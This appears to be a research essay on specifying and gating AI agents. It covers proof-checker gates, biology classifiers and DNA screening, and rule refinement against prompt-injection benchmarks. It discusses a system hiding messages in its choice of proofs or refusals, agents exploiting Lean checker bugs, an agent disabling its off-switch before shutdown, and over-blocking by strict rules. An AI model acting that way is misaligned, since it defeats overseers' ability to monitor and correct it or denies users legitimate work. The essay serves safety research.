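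Fixed rules have a lasting advantage. When an airline finds a mistake in its rule about cancelled flights, an engineer can correct it once, and the correction applies to every later customer. A per-task policy is gone when the task ends, and the next request gets a new, untested one. Developers can improve the model that writes the policies with experience, but they can't check a particular user's policy in advance.

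## Scientific agents: dangerous knowledge and exact specifications

A policy for a refund can name the right payee because the payee is already in the user's records. Nobody can list the right results of a research project in advance, because research is meant to find new ones. A rule that permits only known results therefore blocks the main purpose of the work.

The same result can also help one person cure a disease and another cause one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

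Some fields suit formal specifications much better than others. In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In biology, researchers usually have to test a molecule in a laboratory to find out whether it works, and the danger it poses may depend on who has it. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

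### Agents that output only proofs

An agent could be limited to outputting a formal proof, with a gate that releases the proof only if a proof checker accepts it. The agent couldn't send email, browse the web or talk to anyone. Yudkowsky's theorem machine, his example of a system that is safe but useless for saving the world, is even more restricted.

Such a narrow output can still be very valuable. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had confined Claude to writing proofs, but a gate that released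 only proofs would have let this one through.

The communities applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independent checkers.

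The first test is a small version of the specification problem. Xena illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is a whole number of at least 3. The statement becomes false if someone writes it in Lean for all "natural numbers", because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No agent could prove the faulty version, so the mistake would waste effort but would not lead the checker to accept a false result. A statement that is accidentally too easy would be worse, because an agent could prove it and the checker would accept the proof.

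Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Other statements depend on far more unvetted code. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

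In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that the paper was "checked in Lean" could easily assume the main theorem had been checked.

The checker can also be wrong. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding bugs in software, including Lean's proof checker. An agent that exploited such a bug could get a false theorem accepted. Lean now comes with additional checkers, and one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. This proof does not rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Lean also includes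 a version written in another language.

Claude wrote con-leche under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, so a checker written by Claude helped to verify a proof written by Claude. It therefore matters that Lean's official checker and several third-party checkers also accepted the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner calls the worry about cheating agents theoretical. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to.

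A gate of this kind should also check the agent's output without running it. Compiling Lean code can execute parts of it, and Xena put an earlier 13-million-line proof in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checkers on an inert export of the Riemann proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect the checkers.

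### One bit of choice

Even an inert proof can carry a hidden message, because a theorem usually has many proofs and a system can encode information in its choice among them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), for example, describes checks of the original proof and lists a shortened one dated five days later. If one line in 1,000 of a 17-million-line proof could take either of two forms, the proof could carry 17,000 bits, or about a page of text.

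Ammann's uniqueness requirement would close this channel by leaving the system one bit of choice, whether to answer or decline. Some mathematical questions meet it. For example, "What are the prime factors of 8,051, in increasing order?" has only one correct answer, 83 and 97.

The task "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" does not have a unique answer. Designers could make it unique by asking for the shortest proof, with ties broken alphabetically. But the system would then have to show that no shorter proof exists, which for a long proof could mean ruling out an astronomical number of candidates.

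It would be easier to keep the proof inside the gate and release only the checker's verdict. For the Riemann hypothesis, the verdict alone would have been valuable, because mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the hypothesis, but they also want the ideas in the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used AI to draft a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright, so readers still need the Lean files.

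If designers instead limit how much information the system can convey through its choice of answer, as Ammann would allow, a simple program could help by rewriting every proof in a standard form, with standard names and a fixed order of steps. The system would still choose the main line of argument, so it could use that choice to hide some information.

The one-bit limit also applies to each question separately, so a system that receives 1,000 questions could send up to 1,000 bits through its choice of which ones to answer. The gate can't distinguish refusals made because the system found no answer from refusals made to send a signal.

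### Correct answers that are unsafe to release

An answer can be dangerous even when it is the only correct one. Some encryption depends on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Only one pair is correct, and anyone can check it by multiplying. A gate that required only correctness and uniqueness would release the primes to anyone who asked, and that person could then break the encryption. The harm would come from the question itself, not from the system's choice among several correct answers.

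Proving that an answer is correct does not prove that releasing it is safe. A proof checker needs no world model, because a theorem is true whatever people do with it. To prove that release is safe, a verifier would need a model of who will read the answer and what they might do.

In December 2026, two AI companies had to make such a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The findings are dangerous only because they are correct, since a mistaken attack would not break the cryptography.

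Adversaries learned from the announcement that weaknesses exist and that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share them. But defenders learned the same thing and now have a reason to switch to those standards early. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They decided what to disclose, and when, in consultation with the government.

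Few theorems are this sensitive, so a gate could release most proofs automatically and send results that bear on cryptography to human reviewers. Those results would be hard to recognise, because much cryptography depends on problems from number theory, which is also the field of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Ammann's rule for DNA sequences

Ammann proposed blocking any biological sequence that could help a virus enter human cells. She was trying to write a formal rule without modelling everything a sequence might do, in answer to a critic who said that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule.

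Her rule needs much less, and it doesn't predict how ill anyone would become. The checker pairs each protein that the virus's DNA encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and models how they interact in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus get into a cell, the sequence passes. A virus that can't enter human cells can't infect a person, because it can't multiply outside a cell. Ammann calls the rule a sound over-approximation because it is meant to exclude every virus that could infect people, even if that means excluding some useful sequences.

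The rule blocks many gene therapies because they use a disabled virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. It would still block them if it used a more accurate model of cell entry, because that model would correctly predict that the virus enters cells.

The fuller version of her plan starts with a broader test, which flags proteins that bind to proteins in human cell membranes. Ammann acknowledges that this test alone would also flag many useful sequences, including drugs. Insulin, for example, works by binding to a membrane receptor. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an AI model designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, which is the first step in developing many drugs. One target was EGFR, a receptor on human cells that several cancer drugs block, so Ammann's broader test would flag every successful design for it.

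The antibody stock in the plan's second stage is meant to recover the useful sequences. A database stores the antibody designs, hospitals and clinics can make the antibodies as needed, and a monitoring system searches large collections of genetic samples for the flagged sequences.

This stage relies on being able to recover from the danger instead of preventing it. Similarly, a car's controller may drive fast as long as the brakes can still stop the car. But brakes act almost at once, while antibodies have to reach infected people in time. Viruses also mutate, and new variants made several antibody drugs ineffective during the COVID-19 pandemic. To guarantee recovery, a verifier would need a model of how fast the virus spreads and mutates, and how fast hospitals can treat people.

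### Whether the rule is sound

The rule is sound for the specification "this virus will not infect a human" if the model of cell entry is right, but it is not sound for "this sequence will not harm anyone", because a protein can do harm without entering a cell. For example, the venom components that led to captopril act on an enzyme on the outer surface of blood-vessel cells, so the rule would permit them.

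The broader binding test would flag these components, since the enzyme sits in the membrane. But other venom components act on clotting proteins in the blood, which neither test examines. Both tests would also permit a virus that infected only crops, even if it could cause a famine.

The model of entry would also have to cover sugars on the cell surface, not just proteins. Influenza viruses attach to these sugars, so a model without them could wrongly pass a virus that infects people.

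Designers could add a rule for each gap, but each new rule may also block useful work. For example, a rule against every protein that affects clotting would exclude treatments for haemophilia. Ammann offers the cell-entry rule only as a way to guarantee that a virus won't infect people. A designer who used it as a general test of safety would treat infection as a proxy for harm.

### Screening DNA orders

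Companies that make DNA to order already use another kind of gate. Their software looks for known proteins of concern, an expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. It allows anything that doesn't resemble a known danger, so it permits most new research but can also miss new dangers.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well such software detects dangerous AI-designed proteins. According to the technology news site heise online, they used an open-source AI to generate over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. Thousands passed undetected. The researchers then helped the providers update their software. In a second trial, the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according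 to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

The variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work as real proteins, so some of the 3% may be harmless. But the 3% is a share of the variants tested, not the chance that an attack would succeed, and an attacker could also generate many variants. The trial used only variants of known proteins. The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting new proteins of concern a significant future challenge.

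The 97% figure also doesn't measure over-blocking, because it covers only dangerous sequences. Even a low false-alarm rate could create a lot of work. If a company received a million orders a year, 10 of them dangerous, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 harmless orders. At 0.01%, it would flag about 100, which a small team could investigate.

The table compares three rules on the assumption that each works as designed. The first, which Omohundro favours, is the list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved.

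| Order | Approved list | Cell-entry rule | List of known dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmless enzyme | Blocked | Permitted | Permitted |
| New gene therapy that enters cells | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted |
| Known toxin that acts outside cells | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked |
| New toxin that acts outside cells and resembles no known one | Blocked | Permitted | Permitted |

Only the approved list blocks both toxins, but it also blocks both useful orders. Combining the cell-entry rule with the list of known dangers would block the gene therapy and still permit the new toxin.

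### Safeguards for everyone and vetted access for researchers

AI developers who serve the public don't have a formal definition of a dangerous biology question. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag risky requests. When it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which was supposed to give the user a weaker answer instead of none.

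Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It had found in testing that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while researchers improved the classifiers, which would also have kept it from people with no interest in biology.

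According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Even with a low average, the safeguards can badly affect one group. If 2% of sessions were about biology, blocking all of them would add only 2 percentage points to the average, but biologists would get the weaker model every time. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. Constantin's later *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described complaints that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

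In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. Most of that reduction came from everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". This is stronger evidence of blocked research than the users' complaints, though it doesn't show how many projects were affected.

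*Made with Fable 5.1* gives some idea of what researchers were missing. Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with fewer restrictions, designed proteins for 12 targets. Outside organisations tested the designs and found that nearly 50% were viable binders, compared with a typical rate of 10–15% in the field. A researcher without access probably loses less than this gap suggests, because they can still use the weaker model and other design tools.

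A better classifier can recognise more harmless questions, but it can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same request. Vetting helps establish who is asking, so Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

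Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with the same virology method, and 10 of them intend harm.

| Rule | Harmful requests admitted | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permit everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 990 |
| Permit vetted people, who include 800 legitimate users and 1 attacker | 1 | 190 |

With these invented numbers, vetting prevents 90% of the harmful uses and preserves about 81% of the legitimate ones.

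The 190 legitimate users without access might include students, independent researchers and people in other countries. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations when it introduced the model in September, but said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

A mistake in vetting can also be more serious than a mistake by a classifier. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the attacker gets one answer, but an attacker who passes vetting can keep asking until someone notices. Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place for vetted users and can withdraw their access to the model, but it can't take back a method they have already learned.

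## Improving a specification step by step

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology question, then loosened them about two months later. It could instead have answered everything at first and blocked whatever turned out to be dangerous. Both approaches might lead to the same rule, but a developer who starts strict will refuse harmless questions along the way, while one who starts permissive will answer some dangerous ones before learning to block them.

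### Starting strict or starting loose

When the first version of a specification is too strict, people usually find out at once. For example, a refund doesn't arrive, the user complains, and the harm is a delay. But the developer may learn that a specification is too loose only after it has caused damage. A leaked password can't be made secret again, and the leak can go unnoticed for months.

Starting with a strict specification makes sense when the possible harm is hidden or irreversible, but over-blocking can also cause harm or go unnoticed. A hospital agent that wrongly refuses an urgent order can hurt a patient. Users may also stop complaining because they have given up on the system, so a developer who counts only complaints may think a bad rule has improved. Starting with a loose specification makes more sense when mistakes are obvious, small and easy to undo, as with edits to files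 when the user has kept earlier versions.

### What a proof still covers after a change

Suppose engineers have proved that an agent never spends more than £300 a week. The proof also shows that it never spends more than £400, because the looser rule permits everything the stricter one does. But the agent becomes more useful only if it starts spending the extra £100, and the old proof doesn't cover an agent that does. If the engineers instead cut the limit to £200, they need a new proof, since the agent may have been spending £250.

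A proof that the rule itself is safe carries over in the opposite direction, from a looser rule to a stricter one. If engineers have shown that no pattern of spending within £300 a week can bankrupt the user, the same is true of £200. Raising the limit to £400 requires a new argument, but only for weeks in which the agent spends between £300 and £400. If P₁ is the old permitted set and P₂ is the new, larger one, the engineers have to check P₂ \ P₁. A gate makes it fairly easy to prove that an agent obeys a rule, so most of the work in loosening a rule is checking what the new version adds to the permitted set.

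### The refinement loop

Developers can improve both errors by repeating five steps:

1. Propose a rule.
2. Search for harmful trajectories that the rule permits and useful ones that it forbids.
3. Ask people to judge the cases that the search finds.
4. Revise the rule, or the world model, to fit their judgements.
5. Verify the new version and run it on all the old cases again.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect AI to do much of the searching for flaws in a draft specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes narrow AI systems that generate counterexamples to a draft or surprising implications of it, so that people notice what they left out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also critique a draft or generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ.

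Cases where candidate rules differ help people choose between them. The rules "no emails to outsiders" and "no emails after six o'clock" differ on an email to a customer at noon and an email to a colleague at seven. Both permit an email to a colleague at noon, so asking about that one wouldn't help anyone choose. If a developer has 1,000 candidate rules and each answer eliminates half of them, ten answers are enough to leave one. Reviewers might read ten such questions carefully, even though they stop reading hundreds of routine approval requests. But this method can't reveal a harm that every candidate permits, so developers also need cases from past incidents and deliberate attacks.

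*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for version control and shared editing for specifications, as programmers already have for code. ARIA plans to store specifications as structured objects instead of text, so that software can identify a constraint that two people's edits violate together. For example, one editor might require every deleted file to have a backup, while another lets the agent delete old backups. If the edits were on different lines, a program that merges text would accept both, even though together they let the agent delete the last copy of a file. ARIA also wants each check to cover only what a change affects, so that adding one fact doesn't require rechecking the whole database.

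### One deletion rule in four versions

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 deletions that an agent proposed. People judge that 900 are harmless and necessary for the user's task, and that the other 100 would destroy data someone still needs. The counts in the table are invented.

| Version of the rule | Harmful deletions admitted (of 100) | Necessary deletions blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Never delete | 0 | 900 |
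| 2. Delete only if a backup exists | 15 | 500 |
| 3. Delete only if an identical backup exists outside the folder, or if the agent created the file during this task and nobody has changed it since | 2 | 200 |
| 4. As version 3, but move everything else to a holding folder and delete it after 30 days | 5 | 20 |

Version 2 allows 400 useful deletions that version 1 blocked, but the search finds 15 harmful ones that it also allows. In some, the backup is a month old and lacks the user's recent work. In others, the backup is inside the folder that the agent is deleting. The search also finds that the rule blocks the agent from removing its own temporary files, which nobody backs up.

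Version 3 deals with all three problems and reduces both errors, so it is neither stricter nor looser than version 2. Two harmful deletions remain. In both, the identical backup is on a disk that is about to fail.

Version 4 permits 180 more necessary deletions, but it also permits three more losses in which nobody misses the files within 30 days. It still blocks 20 necessary deletions because the user needs the disk space immediately and files in the holding folder take up just as much space. Whether this trade is worthwhile can't be calculated. A photographer, for example, might want version 3 for original pictures and version 4 for everything else.

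The search can find the old backups only if the world model records what each backup contains. If the model records only that a backup exists, version 2 passes every check, and the developer won't learn of the problem until a user loses a month's work. Improving a rule therefore often requires first adding a distinction to the world model.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. If its specification absolutely forbids both crossing the line and hitting the cyclist, the car has no permitted action. The self-driving car company nuTonomy dealt with such conflicts by ranking its rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) calls the ranked set of rules a rulebook.

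*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines how prioritized rules rank outcomes. Each rule r assigns an outcome x a number r(x), which measures how badly x violates the rule. Outcome x ranks at least as high as outcome y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-priority rule r′ that x violates less (r′(x) < r′(y)). Crossing the line violates the lane rule more but the more important cyclist rule less, so the car crosses.

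Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules, in which neither of the top two has priority over the other. If one outcome does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the rulebook ranks neither outcome above the other, and the car may produce either. The designers can settle this later by giving one of the two rules priority.

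Adding a priority never reverses an earlier strict preference. The ranking of two outcomes depends only on the most important rules on which they differ. A new priority can remove some of these rules from the comparison but can't add others. Designers can therefore refine a rulebook one decision at a time without undoing earlier decisions.

A rulebook ranks outcomes and doesn't forbid any, so the best available outcome may still be harmful. That suits a moving car, which has to do something. An assistant can usually decline, so it also needs limits it may never exceed. Dalrymple and colleagues combine the two approaches in an example where a self-driving car follows a rulebook in the situations its designers have modelled. Outside those situations, a backup system maintains a smaller, more restricted set of requirements.

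### Relaxing an impact penalty

Designers can also loosen a specification gradually by lowering the weight on a penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed penalising an AI system for changing the world. The system maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact and μ is the weight on the penalty. They would measure impact by comparing the world with one in which the system was never turned on. The comparison would track millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, so that a system could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.

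With a very large μ, the system does almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the second challenge of their approach, after defining impact. A designer can start with a μ this large and reduce it until the system becomes useful. Whether this is safe depends on which plan the system adopts first. Suppose a useful plan has a value of 5 and an impact of 3, and a harmful plan has a value of 8.

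- If the harmful plan has an impact of 10, the system adopts the useful plan once μ falls below about 1.67. It switches to the harmful plan only when μ falls below about 0.43, so the designer has a wide range in which to stop.
- If the harmful plan has an impact of only 4, the system goes straight from doing nothing to the harmful plan when μ falls below 2. It never adopts the useful plan at any setting.

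The second case could arise if the measure of impact misses most of what makes the plan harmful. To reduce the risk of such trades, Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested a penalty of this kind. They give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward is:

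R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The extra goals can be random. Breaking a machine interferes with almost any goal that involves it, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals will probably avoid breaking the machine. In one test, an agent had to reach a target on a small grid without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. Five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid trapping the crate.

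When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the target. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, and the agent received a penalty of λ for losing the chance to pursue the extra goals. When λ was very small, side effects began to appear. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough.

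The penalty failed in a test with an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch one step before it would have been shut down, when the comparison with doing nothing still showed almost no difference. The penalty was therefore only 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250. A designer who only watched λ would have missed this problem, because the fault was in how the penalty measured impact. Turner and colleagues propose comparing longer sequences of actions.

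According to a later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), researchers still have trouble even defining low impact. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ automatically while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful for limiting wrong refunds, but it would be a poor safeguard against a disaster that can happen only once, because it still allows some undesirable outcomes.

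### Expanding a region already known to be safe

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning machines, is designed to loosen limits without causing any harm. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to small drones with four rotors. Engineers begin with controller settings that they know are safe. The algorithm tests only settings it has certified as safe. From those that might perform best or might let it certify new settings, it selects the one whose results are most uncertain.

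The algorithm certifies new settings by assuming that safety can't change too abruptly. Suppose a test shows that setting 5 has a safety margin of at least 2, and that the margin can't fall by more than 4 for each unit of change. Every setting between 4.5 and 5.5 must then be safe. If a test at 5.5 shows a margin of at least 3, the algorithm can extend the safe region to 6.25. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that if the region can grow, it must do so after a limited number of tests.

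SafeOpt can't cross a dangerous gap. If settings from 4 to 7 and from 9 to 10 are safe, but 8 is dangerous, an engineer who starts at 5 will never reach 9, even if it is the best setting. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to vibrations caused by heat and sound, points out this limitation.

For an assistant, the method suits numerical limits better than rules about content. A developer could raise a spending limit by £10 at a time if each small increase adds only a little risk. No similar measure of distance works for emails, because adding the word "not" can turn a harmless instruction into a dangerous one. The guarantee also fails if the engineers underestimate how quickly safety can change.

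### How much a clean record proves

Developers often loosen a rule after a long period without harm. If each case causes harm with probability p, the chance that n independent cases cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Therefore, n harmless cases rule out a harm rate above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

To show that the rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 cases without harm. At 1,000 cases a day, that takes 300 days. If harm occurs once during the test, the developer needs about 474,000 cases in total. If people notice only half of all harms, the developer needs 600,000 cases without observed harm instead of 300,000.

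Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. The 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about three per million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. They also warn that the result may stop being valid, for example if people drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them.

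Over-blocking takes much less evidence to measure than under-blocking, because developers can usually tolerate a much higher rate of it. A run of 300 tasks without a false block is enough to show that a rule wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of tasks. This is another reason to start strict, since a developer can discover within a day that a rule is too strict but may need a year to show that it isn't too loose.

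A clean record under the old rule also isn't evidence that behaviour the new rule permits for the first time is safe. If only one task in 100 uses the new permission, collecting 300,000 uses takes 30 million tasks. Attackers don't choose their cases at random, so no number of ordinary cases can show how often a deliberate attack would succeed. A proof of an upper limit on the possible loss can replace this kind of evidence, but only for losses that the world model includes.

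### Systems that revise their own rules

Researchers have begun to automate the refinement loop for agents. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that turns each proposed tool call into a record with a fixed set of possible values. For example, the record may show whether a recipient's address came from the user or an untrusted email. A language model drafts rules about these records, and a program called Z3 searches for any combination of values that the rules permit but a security requirement forbids.

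Successful attacks show where rules are missing, and ordinary tasks that the gate blocks show where rules are too strict. The language model's instructions allow it to use evidence from attacks only to restrict what an agent can do, and forbid exceptions for individual test cases. In the main experiment, the researchers ran ten rounds with human review, then made no further changes to the policy.

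They refined one policy on AgentDyn, where every task requires a new plan along the way, and another on the more predictable AgentDojo. They then tested both policies on both benchmarks with the same agent.

| Policy | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
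| Refined on the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Refined on the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

On familiar tasks, refinement stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded and made the agent moderately less useful, but on unfamiliar ones the agent could hardly do anything. Zhang and colleagues describe the transferred policies as maintaining "absolute safety", but the AgentDyn test included only about 280 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, zero successes would show only that the attack success rate is below about 1%.

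The 60% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers probably tested the policy on some of the same tasks they had used to refine it. They divided combinations of task and attack between refinement and testing, and the AgentDyn percentages are consistent with a test on all 60 of its tasks. The agent would have completed 46 of them with no policy, 36 with the policy refined on AgentDyn and 6 with the policy refined on the other benchmark.

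They also tried the loop without human review, using five rounds and half of the training data. The agent completed 53% of AgentDyn tasks with a policy written by DeepSeek-v4-pro, and 32% and 28% with policies from two other models. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any of the three policies, so the weaker ones failed by being too strict. Z3 covers every combination of values in the records, but it can't detect a harm that the records don't describe. A language model also fills in some of the values, and a mistake there can let a harmful call through.

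*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's whole "harness", the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools and checks what it does. After each round, a language model examines the failures, attributes them to a part of the harness and proposes a small change to that part. The system keeps the change only if the safety score rises and the usefulness score doesn't fall.

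The researchers refined the harness on 15 tasks and reserved 185 others for the final test. Compared with the first version, successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and unsafe behaviour in tasks without an attack fell from 25.7% to 19.8%. The share of tasks the agent completed while under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, the harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%. This is progress on both errors, but the agent still behaves unsafely in about a fifth of ordinary tasks, which is far from any guarantee of safety. For the main test, the researchers also don't report how many tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

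One learned rule shows why people need to judge the cases. A user asked the agent to "download the best note-taking app on my phone". The benchmark counts installing an app on the user's behalf as unsafe, so the system learned to recommend apps and leave the installation to the user. Many users would regard that as over-blocking, because they had asked for the app to be installed. The loop can't detect this mistake because it treats the benchmark's judgement as correct. On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 both proposed the changes and judged the results, so it could make the same error in both roles.

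### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA originally hoped to turn this sort of work into a general method. Under the first thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme, it aimed to show that a gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable applications of AI. Experts would write new safety specifications when the old ones fell short, and software would store the changes as patches. ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part, which ARIA describes as supporting "a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow".

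In November 2025, ARIA said it had stopped selecting an organisation for this part of the programme, and it has since listed this part as cancelled. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple attributed the decision to the speed of AI progress. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team, and thought ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

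The programme's 2026 thesis gives a second reason for the change in emphasis. Countries had become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers, so ARIA turned to making society more resilient. Neither reason was the failure of a general-purpose gatekeeper, and ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about whether such a gatekeeper could work, but ARIA is no longer funding the project that was meant to develop one.

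The tools now have a wider purpose, which includes verifying ordinary software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control. ARIA's current cybersecurity projects also include a refinement loop. Teams build software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. The attackers can find dangers that the proof's assumptions left out and that another round of proving would miss.

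### Whether patching ever ends

The refinement loop resembles the practice that advocates of guaranteed safe AI criticise, in which developers test a system, patch the failures and test it again. Since nobody can test every situation, there will always be another failure to patch.

In a finite model, revisions can eventually rule out every harmful trajectory if each one forbids at least one more and no later revision permits it again. Similarly, a developer who starts with a strict specification and keeps loosening it can reach the most permissive safe controller, where one exists. In practice, new tools and new kinds of fraud keep appearing, so the specification needs continual revision. Safety work in medicine and aviation is also continual, and Dietterich accepts this as part of keeping any system safe.

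The important quantity is the harm that gaps cause before developers close them. Suppose a rule has ten common gaps that each cause harm in one task in 1,000, and 1,000 rare gaps that each cause harm in one task in a million. Together they cause harm in about 1.1% of tasks. Closing the ten common gaps reduces this to 0.1%. To reduce it to 0.01% by patching, developers would have to find and close 900 of the rare gaps, each of which shows up only about once in a million tasks.

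A broader rule can close many gaps at once. The weekly spending limit does this for payment fraud, whereas a list of fraudulent accounts needs a new entry for each thief. For small losses, a spending limit and regular patches may be enough. Patching is inadequate for harms that are unacceptable even once, because the first patch comes only after the harm has happened. It is also weak against attackers, who can search for rare gaps.

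If developers start from a sound rule and loosen it only after checking each addition, the remaining problem is that the rule still forbids some useful actions. They can keep loosening it indefinitely without allowing any harm that the model covers. The rule may block much useful work at first, as happened with the agent that completed 6 of 60 tasks under a policy from another benchmark. A domain-specific agent faces this problem once, but a general-purpose assistant faces it again in every new field, unless software writes a new policy for each request, as Sapien does.
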